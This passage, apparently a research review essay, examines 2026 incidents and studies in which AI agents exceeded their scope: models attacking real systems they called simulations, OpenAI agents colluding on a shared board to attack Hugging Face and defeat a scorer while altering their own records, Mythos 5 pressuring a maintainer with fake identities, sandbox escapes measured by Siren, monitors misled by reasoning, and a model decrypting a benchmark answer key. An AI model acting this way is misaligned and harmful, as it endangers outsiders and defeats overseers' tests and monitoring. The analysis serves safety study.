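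Continuing another model's run for a turn is an odd test because the newer model inherits a plan it might never have made, so the researchers also built scenarios in which models started from scratch. A language model acting as an automated auditor simulated the environment. One scenario was a CTF exercise, set on a simulated internet, whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. The researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful act, such as planting malware or deceiving a person. Another scenario gave models ordinary programming and data work that they could not finish without testing or breaking the limits of their sandbox.

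| Model | Severely harmful act in the CTF exercise | Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The drop from about 80% to about 30% on the CTF exercise is large, but Mythos 5 was an outlier. Opus 4.8, at 39%, was only slightly worse than the two newest models, and Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had lower rates than both of those, though weaker skills may partly explain that. The sandbox results show a steadier improvement across generations. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but in its own figures Sonnet 4.6 tried more often.

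The CTF exercise also can't reproduce the original error, in which models mistook real systems for a simulation. In every run with a severely harmful act, the model had correctly said that something in front of it was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs, and in the other 24% it accepted that the computers were real but took the people it dealt with for bots or actors. The exercise therefore measures what a model does once it has recognised a simulation. The newer models concluded less often that something was fake, and were less likely to act harmfully when they did. The auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment.

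### The July account and the September correction

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On that reading, the models attacked real systems while acting on a false belief that they had taken from their instructions, arguably with good reason. Anthropic also noted that the model that stopped was the most recent one, and cautiously said this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better.

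By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had added two faults in the models to the operational failure: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for a narrow task. The September assessment calls the first biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively in favour of what it is already doing, and the second recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said they were.

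The two accounts overlap more than the change in tone suggests, because a model can hold a false belief sincerely even if it reached that belief through biased reasoning. The accounts differ on whether the belief was reasonable and how much of the model's behavior it explains.

Much of the evidence favours the July account. The instructions were false, and exercise designers do include realistic details. Mythos 5 abandoned its original route whenever it received a plain statement that the host was real, and the internal model stopped whenever its own reasoning contained one. Neither result would make sense if the models were indifferent to whether the host was real.

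But false belief cannot explain what Opus 4.7 did, because it knew that the company was real. According to the July account, the model assumed that the company was part of the challenge, but this assumption was weak enough that the model gave it up in the replays after one further question. The July account also does not explain why strong hints that the situation was real changed what Mythos 5 said but not what it did. The hopeful comparison between models looks much weaker too, now that the internal model is known to stop in only 5.5% of replays.

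Of the two September diagnoses, recklessness has the firmer support because it rests on the models' actions. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 both continued even as they said or estimated that there was a real chance they were harming outsiders. Biased reasoning also has good support, but its extent is uncertain because it depends on how much the models should have trusted their instructions. The most direct test would be to rerun the exercises with accurate instructions about internet access, but Anthropic has not reported doing so.

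The operational failure remains important after the September account. Anthropic still believes none of the incidents would have happened if Irregular's environments had been isolated as intended, and it has since tightened its test infrastructure.

### Looking inside the models

It is harder to tell whether the models were sincere than whether they were biased. Mythos 5 gave contradictory answers to different questions, so at least some of its answers can't have been honest reports of a stable belief. But a language model may have no stable belief to report, and its answers can change with the wording of a question even if it doesn't intend to mislead. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest in its reasoning.

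The researchers looked for hidden doubts by examining activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. One tool turns activations into a written description. Another measures how closely they resemble the activations that usually come before a particular word. With the second tool, the researchers detected words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. At 44 of the 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation, the written descriptions contained a sign that the environment was real, but the model's own text did not.

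This evidence is weak, as the company itself says. The difference between 11.6% and 8.2% is small. The tool that writes descriptions sometimes produces made-up details, and the assessment doesn't report how often it would produce the same signal in an environment that really was simulated, which makes 44 out of 234 hard to interpret.

The tool also consistently described 103 of 2,430 answers from Mythos 5 and 10 of 210 from the internal model as building a justification for continuing. An answer that argues that the environment is a simulation is itself a justification for continuing, so the tool may only have been describing the text. The researchers found no such signal when the internal model admitted that its targets were real and stopped. But if that comparison used only the 15 answers left over from the same experiment, a rate of 10 in 210 would predict fewer than one case, so finding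 none would be weak evidence of a difference.

Most of the other percentages depend on language models as graders. The researchers designed the graders and read a portion of what they flagged, but could not check everything. They trust comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually err the same way in both. The effects of the scope reminders and of the notice on the real company's system are therefore fairly reliable, while the 82% for Mythos 5 is less so. For each model, all the replays also come from a single run. Hundreds of replays can show what Mythos 5 tends to do from a particular point in that run, but not how often it would reach that point.

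An agent's biased reasoning about where it is can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems, a model that reviews records after the fact, on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, apparently because Mythos 5's references to a simulation led it to treat them as harmless. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and outputs, the monitor flagged about half.

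### Where the bias may come from

Models do much of their training in simulated environments. Reinforcement learning, which has a model practise tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, often uses imitation websites and applications. A model that concludes during training that it is in a simulation will therefore usually be right. Anthropic suggests this may incline its models to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure.

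The training records partly support this. In about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it by saying that nothing was real. In one episode, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card. The rate was higher than for most other recent models, but it fell during training, so training does not seem to have rewarded the behaviour directly.

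A training decision probably made things worse. The company had early versions of exercises that teach a model to accept failure, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only if it stops. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without, and released the one without because staff found it much more usable, a choice it now considers a mistake. Starting from the same midpoint in training, a version given a wider set of these exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the released version and 5.2 for the model at the midpoint.

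But biased reasoning alone does not explain why some models did more harm than others. On a similar test, Opus 4.6 was among the worst models for biased reasoning and Mythos 5 did better, yet Mythos 5 committed severely harmful acts almost four times as often as Opus 4.6 in the CTF exercise. Greater skill, persistence or willingness to take risks must explain at least part of that gap. The researchers did not find a single root cause.

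### METR's investigation

Nearly everything known about these incidents comes from Anthropic, whose models caused them, so an outside investigation would be valuable. By September, Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR for one. The agreement gave METR access to records from beyond the period of the incidents and to employees, who could share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks and could be extended. METR had apparently not published its findings by early December 2026.

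METR has since published other work on Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report from August, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, drew on much more private information but covered AI's role in speeding up AI research. On October 15, before either review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's. None of this is a check on the replay experiments. For now, outsiders can examine only the Mythos 5 run, because Anthropic has released that record and withheld the others to protect the organisations affected.

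## The OpenAI and UK AI Security Institute incidents

The OpenAI disclosure that led Anthropic to search its own records concerned a much larger event. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Later that month, agents that AISI was testing acted against strangers on the internet. Anthropic's models mostly erred by misjudging whether a system was real or part of the exercise. In the OpenAI and AISI cases, agents often knew they shouldn't do what they were doing, or said so when asked, but did it anyway.

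### How isolated agents found one another

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from OpenAI's records. Two of the researchers work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

On July 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit one specified weakness in a program and retrieve a flag. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in its own sandbox, but they all installed software from the same internal server, which did not hide one user's activity from another.

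Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness did not allow a break-in. The benchmark's developers had not intended this, and it can be hard to check in advance whether a task is possible. Agents began looking for ways to cheat, usually because their task was impossible, and noticed traces of other agents on the shared server. One agent started a message board there. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and by July 13 about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

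On the first evening, many messages were questions and requests. Later ones mostly shared information and ideas for cheating, although some agents worked together on the intended solution to the benchmark. The great majority of the agents OpenAI launched never took part, but most may never have found the board, so their absence doesn't show that they would have chosen not to.

### What the agents got right and wrong

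| What agents concluded | Was it true? |
|---|---|
| Other agents were working nearby and could exchange messages | Yes |
| Their own task was impossible | Yes, in many cases |
| They could work out the correct flag for any task without a break-in | Yes, and one agent confirmed it against a real flag |
| The scorer would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way | No |
| Attacking Hugging Face was outside their task | Yes |

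The agents worked out how to produce the flags within hours of the board's creation. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how each agent had obtained its flag, so they did not use this knowledge. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully on the first night.

Instead, they came to believe that a flag they had already seen would count against them. They thought the scorer would look for the first place a flag appeared in an agent's record, so an early sighting would disqualify even a convincing break-in later. Some warned new arrivals not to look at their own flags. Between the evening of July 9 and the start of the attack, most of the activity on the board was research on defeating the scorer. Some agents also altered the records of their own actions, and the investigators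 found small alterations in about 7% of the records they evaluated.

The mistake was reasonable at first, because a published description is good evidence of how a benchmark works, though it can't establish how one company has set it up. The mistake was also hard to correct by experience, since submitting an answer ended an agent's run and the agent could not come back to report its score. But the agents were inconsistent, because they reasoned openly about cheating even though a scorer that read their full records would have seen that reasoning too.

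The agents became interested in Hugging Face because of the same false belief. They hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there that would show how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues think this mattered more to the agents than stealing solutions, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solutions. By the afternoon of July 11, about 60% of the board's messages and files related to the attack. The agents gained deep access to Hugging Face's systems but learned little that helped them with the scorer.

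If the agents had known how OpenAI scored them, they would probably have submitted their flags without attacking Hugging Face. They would still have cheated, and the resulting false scores might have been much harder for OpenAI to notice than an attack on another company.

### Out of scope, and they knew it

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined because they thought the research would be useful to many agents and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

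Opus 4.7 went wrong partly because it seldom considered whether it had the authority to act. The OpenAI agents correctly identified the limit of their authority and then exceeded it, so better orientation would not have helped them here.

The 90% figure needs careful interpretation because many of the agents on the board had got there by looking for a way to cheat, so they were already more willing than most to break rules. The hundreds of agents also did not decide independently, since they ran on a handful of models, read the same messages and could see that others had already joined. An agent that found the Hugging Face credentials by itself might have behaved differently.

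The agents also developed rules for claiming, pausing or vetoing work. They used these rules to manage shared tools and avoid interfering with one another, but the rules worked imperfectly, and some disagreements turned into open conflict. An agent could follow the rules and have the approval of every other agent on the board without being authorized by anyone at OpenAI.

### What a group can find out

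Agents that share their discoveries are more likely to learn of something rare. Suppose each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing a particular clue. If 1,200 agents look independently, the chance that at least one notices it is about 70%, and that agent can tell the others through a message board. This figure is an overestimate because copies of the same model tend to overlook the same things, although these agents were working on many different tasks, which should reduce the overlap.

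A group can also run experiments that would be too risky for an individual. Some agents on the board ran tests that were likely to ruin their own task so they could tell the others what happened. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to take part. Some volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing their flag.

One agent did much of the organising. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed on parts of the work. Wijk and colleagues traced 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had at some point received work from this organiser, directly or through other agents, while the other 21 had not.

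The investigators judge that the agents using the board reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. That seems right, although nobody ran the same agents without a board for comparison. In Rani and colleagues' study, extra agents seldom helped the stuck teams, but those agents worked one after another on a single service. The OpenAI agents were far more numerous, worked in parallel and could divide up the work.

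Pooling information did not correct the false belief about scoring. A paper is only one piece of evidence, however many agents read it or hear about it from one another. Repetition on the board may even have made the claim look better supported than it was. The agents quickly shared discoveries that any of them could check, such as how to produce a flag, but they had no comparable way to check a claim about the scorer.

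### Six days inside OpenAI

The investigators had unusually good access, including more than a thousand complete records with the agents' raw reasoning, but they spent only six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits between July 29 and August 16. Wijk and colleagues say they initially thought a name that recurred in the messages referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it belonged to an agent. Other such misunderstandings may well remain.

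OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from June 26 to July 13, and virtually all the records they reviewed were from July 7 or later. The investigation excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The attack slowed on July 12, partly because it had produced so little of use and partly because many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of its main coordinators. The investigators don't know why so many runs ended at once, so we can't tell whether the agents would have given up without that interruption.

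OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account, and it allowed the investigators to quote at most thirty snippets of raw reasoning. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that they considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

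The investigators used AI for most of the reading because each record was extremely long, but they say the AI readers are often unreliable. The broad findings are probably correct, since they rest on thousands of messages. Exact shares, such as the 60% of messages about the attack, are less certain.

### An open connection at AISI

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 runs with seven models in a routine comparison of an existing cyber range with a new one. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. It did not tell the agents to keep away from outside systems or people. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and it stopped all the runs within an hour.

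AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

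Many of the AISI agents, like those at OpenAI, thought they had no legitimate way to finish. The OpenAI agents were often right, but at AISI an error in some of the instructions led agents to believe, wrongly, that the only solution lay outside the intended scope. This can't be the whole explanation, because in other runs Mythos 5 went outside the scope even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly. Most of Anthropic's own cases began in a similar way. Agents may be especially likely to exceed their authority when a task seems hopeless.

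In August, AISI could not say to what extent the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario. AISI and Anthropic then investigated separately while sharing findings, and both published on October 23. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Whether that is fair depends partly on what the model believed. If Mythos 5 believed the maintainer was a scripted character, its behavior was closer to role-playing than to lying.

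### Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a person

UK AISI introduces its follow-up in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues report the results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They took the record of the most serious run at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the harmful code. They had the harness compact the history, then added information to the summary in up to 16 edits. The edits suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the agent was on the real internet.

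The researchers ran replays from each edited summary. In some, they let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the replies from outside systems. In others, they stopped and asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

It took about four edits, on average, for Mythos 5 to say more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every replay.

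An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 31%. In Anthropic's replays, Opus 4.7 likewise responded to a prohibition but not to proof that its target was real.

The result is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's replays of Mythos 5 itself, in which one line saying that a host was live made the model abandon its original route. The instructions for Anthropic's exercise had ruled out internet access, so a live host meant that something had gone wrong. AISI had allowed internet access, so Mythos 5 may not have thought a real system was off limits. Where the information appeared may also matter. Anthropic put its line in the output just before the decision, while AISI put its edits in a long summary that also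 contained the model's plan.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training in good conduct may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they don't know enough about its training to test this. Momentum could also explain some of the effect. All these replays began when the model was about to act, so they don't show what it would have done if it had learned at the start that the maintainer was real.

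Other models had the same inconsistency to a lesser extent. Six of seven models in these replays (Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) frequently attacked in situations where they said that an attack would harm real people. The exception was Opus 5.5. When the researchers instead asked simply whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what models said and what they did only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

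Only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

### Bad reasons for thinking someone is simulated

The researchers also examined the reasons models gave for calling the maintainer simulated. They listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested. In one example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files.

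If human maintainers and staged ones are equally likely to have this file, finding it should not change the odds that the maintainers are staged. A designer of exercises for AI agents might be especially likely to plant such a file, but it would still be weak evidence at most, and Mythos 5 often treated it as conclusive.

Every invalid argument the researchers found favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would allow the model to continue. They take this as a sign of motivated reasoning. It is some evidence of that, but the maintainer was a real person, so arguments for that conclusion had a better chance of being sound. Even an unbiased but careless model would make most of its mistakes when arguing that the maintainer was simulated. Repeating the test with a simulated maintainer would help separate bias from carelessness. A stronger sign of bias is that Mythos 5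 called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on, without new evidence to justify it. It also did worse than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

### A hundred similar scenarios

AISI built 100 simulated security challenges to test whether the incident was a fluke. Each named an in-scope target and began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider, and examined the reasons it gave when it stopped before doing so.

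| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

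Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly decided that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly ran into obstacles or expected to. A more skilled model that behaved like GPT-5.5 might have attacked. Opus 4.8's 8% may also be too low, because it often filled its context window before the test ended.

These rates depend heavily on the test. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 committed severely harmful acts in about a third of runs in Anthropic's CTF exercise, which had no solution within its scope. The rates also differ partly because AISI's figures cover only the last stage of one kind of attack. We can't tell from either set of figures how often these models would do harm in ordinary use.

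GPT-6 Astra's result is especially hard to interpret. In 89% of runs, it correctly stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, since AISI was simulating them. Its attacks were still outside the stated scope, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do to a real person. Mythos 5 made such statements in less than 10% of runs and called the outside services real more often than simulated, so its 60% result is harder to excuse.

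Newer Claude models did better, but this may be because they behave better in general or because they detected what AISI was testing. The possibility of being in a conduct test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but much more often in the later models' runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. AISI's researchers say they can't confidently credit better training.

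### A closed boundary and an open one

OpenAI had tried to keep its agents apart and contained, so the agents had to discover first that they could reach one another and then that they could reach Hugging Face. Their success is evidence of both skill at orientation and poor restraint. AISI's agents already had internet access, so their actions online are mainly evidence of how they judged scope and the people they dealt with. Whether either case counts as an escape is a separate question.

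The two cases also suggest different remedies. If the OpenAI agents had known the truth about the scorer, they would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face, although this is a guess about what they would have done. AISI's replays indicate that learning the truth about the maintainer would have made little difference to Mythos 5 by the time it was ready to act, but a clear prohibition would usually have stopped it.

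One of AISI's agents left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and materials it had created. Later agents found and used these. AISI ran the agents in virtual machines isolated from its other systems, but they could all read from and write to the same public website. Knowledge passed from one run to the next, in a slower and much smaller version of what happened at OpenAI.

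It also affects how to read AISI's figures. Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%). If some of those nine runs built on what an earlier agent had left behind, they were not independent decisions to go out of scope, and the rate could be lower for an agent that found nothing left behind.

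## Deliberately weakened sandboxes and models' awareness of being tested

The incidents of 2026 were unplanned, and for most of them nobody knows how many other agents had the same opportunity and did not take it. A planned test can count both the agents that take an opportunity and those that don't. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Siren, a test that Anthropic now runs on new Claude models before releasing them. Siren gives a model a routine task in a sandbox with a deliberate weakness, and places something outside the sandbox that would help the model finish the task.

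### How Siren works

Siren has 26 weakened sandboxes, which Anthropic built from containers, virtual machines and restrictions within Linux. The tasks are ordinary jobs in software development and server maintenance. Outside each sandbox is a file, a credential or an imitation internet service that would make the job easier. Some scenarios add pressure, such as a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure, but the agent is never told that it may leave. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these elements combine into more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, so every model takes the same test.

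According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (Yang, 2026), the weakened sandboxes run inside a hardened outer sandbox that stops escaped agents from reaching real systems. Anthropic tested six models without the safeguards it puts on its products.

Siren measures whether an agent reaches outside its container, whether it uses what it finds there, and whether that use is misaligned. Suppose the agent repairing the nightly sales report works inside a weakened container, and the database password it needs is in a file elsewhere on the server. Trying to open that file counts as reaching outside, even if the attempt fails. Logging in to the database with the password counts as use. Anthropic calls the use misaligned only if no reasonable reading of the task would allow it, which corresponds to acting without authority. Logging in might be acceptable if the user had said to use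 any credentials on the server, but probably not if the user had said nothing about credentials.

### Looking outside and misusing what is there

Claude Mythos 5 used outside material without reasonable authorisation in 25.8% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 12.7%. The four newest models (Mythos 5.2 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5) did so in only 0.6% to 1.6%, although they still reached outside in 21% to 32%. Even if the model with the highest rate of unauthorised use was also the one that reached outside least often, fewer than 8% of the scenarios in which it reached outside ended in unauthorised use.

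Faisal also describes a separate test of more than 1,800 scenarios, with a similar decline. Mythos 5 used outside material in 39% of the scenarios, compared with 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

An agent often can't find out what it can reach without trying, so some attempts to reach outside the sandbox may be ordinary orientation by an agent that didn't know where the sandbox ended. Others may be deliberate attempts to get around a limit. A single rate that counts both is therefore weak evidence of an agent's intentions.

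The low rates of unauthorised use are more clearly good news, but they would still matter at scale. If one task in a thousand resembled a Siren scenario, and an agent misused what it found in 1% of those, a million tasks would produce ten cases. Anthropic warns against treating the rates as forecasts for real use, because it designed the scenarios to be tempting and nobody knows how often such situations come up.

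Siren mainly measures propensity. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a March 2026 study of capability, reports that leading models could often escape containers with common configuration mistakes when asked to, but none solved the hardest scenarios. Models have become much better at cybersecurity since then, so their propensity probably matters more now than in March.

### Wording and pressure

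Anthropic varied the scenarios to find out what made agents reach outside, and then tried several ways of preventing it.

| Change | Effect on how often models reached outside |
|---|---|
| Remove deadlines and warnings about the cost of failure | Changed by at most 6 percentage points |
| Remove text that gave the agent wide powers on its machine, or that asked for a thorough search and an account of it | Fell by 23 to 26 points in five of six models |
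| Add a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox | Fell by 7 to 33 points |
| Name the type of sandbox and list six rules about its limits | Fell by 68 to 96% |
| Combine the rules, the reporting tool and auto mode | Fell to between 0 and 3.7% of scenarios |

Auto mode is the classifier that Anthropic built for Claude Code. The reductions of 68 to 96% are relative, so a 68% reduction would lower a 30% rate to about 10%.

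Deadlines had a surprisingly small effect, given how easy it is to imagine an agent breaking out under pressure. Broad or demanding instructions, which a sensible user might write, had a much larger effect. An instruction to search thoroughly might have helped the agent that never left its three folders in Wiz Research and Irregular's case. In Siren, the same kind of instruction led agents out of the sandbox. Users who want a thorough search therefore also need to set its limits.

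A fall of 23 to 26 points is about as large as the average rate for some recent models. This is possible if the average includes scenarios both with and without such text, in which case the scenarios with the text account for much of the reaching outside.

The reporting tool gave agents an alternative to exploiting the weakness or abandoning the task. Its effect is consistent with Anthropic's January incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had no working way to quit.

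### Ignorance or disregard

If a plain description of the rules prevents most of the behaviour, part of it probably came from the agents not knowing the rules. They could learn what was reachable by trying, but they could not learn from the machine what the people in charge would accept. They had to guess, and text granting broad authority made a permissive guess more reasonable. Pressure had only a weak effect, which supports this explanation, since an agent that knew the limit and was tempted to break it should have been more sensitive to the stakes.

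But the added text both named the sandbox and gave orders, including one to stop and say so when the task required something the agent did not have. An agent that already suspected a limit and didn't much care about it might still obey a direct order, as Opus 4.7 did in Anthropic's replays. Anthropic could separate the effect of the information from that of the orders by giving some agents only the information and others only the orders.

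The differences between models also suggest that ignorance is not the complete explanation. Yang reports that with the rules, the newest models reached outside in about 2% of scenarios or less, down from 21 to 32%, a reduction of roughly 90% or more. The smallest reduction, 68%, must therefore be for Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1. So at least one of the older models responded less than the newer ones to the same information.

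It is also unclear how long the rules keep working. Siren puts its rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a run. In Anthropic's replays, scope reminders lost much of their effect on Mythos 5 within three turns. The real incidents happened in runs of 10 hours or more, and Siren's routine jobs may be much shorter.

With the rules, the reporting tool and auto mode together, unauthorised use fell to zero in five of the six models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5. A zero is stronger evidence of a low true rate when it comes from more independent trials. A model with a true rate of *p* has probability *(1 − p)ⁿ* of completing *n* independent scenarios without a failure. If all 1,700 scenarios were independent, this probability would be below 5% for any true rate above about 0.18%. But the scenarios use only 26 sandboxes, about 65 scenarios for each, and an agent that behaves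 well in one scenario will often behave well in others with the same sandbox. If the outcome depended entirely on the sandbox, there would be only 26 independent trials, and a true rate of up to about 11% would be consistent with a zero. The right upper limit is somewhere between 0.18% and 11%, probably nearer 0.18%, because the wording of the task clearly affects the outcome too.

Anthropic also used Siren to tune auto mode. If it measured the combined defences on the same scenarios, the result may overstate how well auto mode would perform on scenarios not used for tuning. Anthropic says none of these measures replaces configuring a sandbox properly and fixing its weaknesses.

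### An agent that identified its own test

Another possible explanation for all of Siren's results is that the models recognised the test and behaved accordingly. Anthropic cautions that newer models may be holding back because they suspect a test, according to the blog post *When an agent can escape* (claudenews, 2026). A sandbox with a convenient weakness and a useful password just outside it could well look suspicious.

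Claude Opus 4.6 had already used this kind of recognition to find a test's answers. BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In early 2026, Anthropic found 11 cases in which Opus 4.6 had taken its answer from material about the benchmark itself. In most of them, the answer had leaked through papers and blog posts that discussed the questions. In two runs, however, pkm-wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* reports that the model came to suspect its question belonged to an evaluation, worked out which one, and found and decrypted the answer key. The Decoder adds that the model went through a list of known benchmarks and ruled one out after checking 122 of its questions.

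Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions, and the model still answered 8 correctly. Losing three correct answers out of 1,266 questions lowered its score only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

The case is more important as an example of orientation. Opus 4.6 started with a question and web access, and it identified the test and located the answers. This was easier because the benchmark was public and its questions have a recognisable style. A new, unpublished test would be much harder to identify by name, although a model might still notice that it was being tested.

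The model looked more capable than it was because it recognised BrowseComp. A model that recognised a test of conduct, such as Siren, could look better behaved than it is. Such a test has no answer key, so researchers could not detect the recognition by seeing the model use one.

### What a sandbox reveals about its owner

A model can sometimes tell from the computer it is working on that it is being tested, even if it doesn't recognise the question. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, staff put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and asked it to find out how and why they had deployed it. They had blocked its access to outside networks, except for a route to the language models it needed.

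The agent identified AISI by name and inferred the full name of the employee running the agent. It also described part of AISI's cloud infrastructure and reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research. It used these findings and what it already knew about AISI to conclude that it was in a sandboxed evaluation. AISI removed the clues after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information.

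AISI had asked the agent to investigate, so the experiment shows what an agent can learn, but not how often one would investigate without being asked. Mythos 5, for example, attacked without settling whether its target was real. Still, an agent may come across clues like a name in a settings file while doing something else.

Hiding more may not help either. AISI points out that an empty environment is itself a sign of a test. Working servers accumulate old exports, half-finished notes and badly named folders. If a designer adds such clutter, it has to be consistent, because a detail that doesn't fit the rest is another clue.

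Detecting tests is useful to a model only if it can also recognise real work. A model that called everything a test would catch every evaluation, but it would also treat every real system as an exercise, which is more dangerous than mistaking a test for real work. Researchers can measure how well a model tells the two apart by giving it pairs of records, one from a test and one from real use, and counting how often it rates the test record as more test-like. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The overview *Where we are on evaluation awareness* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Both did better on records of agents at work than on chats, because agents' records contain more details such as folder structures and system settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so current models may well have caught up with people. Classifying someone else's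 record is also easier than keeping an open mind about one's own situation. In Anthropic's replays, fresh copies of Mythos 5 recognised signs that a situation was real after the original had explained them away.

### Awareness that models don't mention

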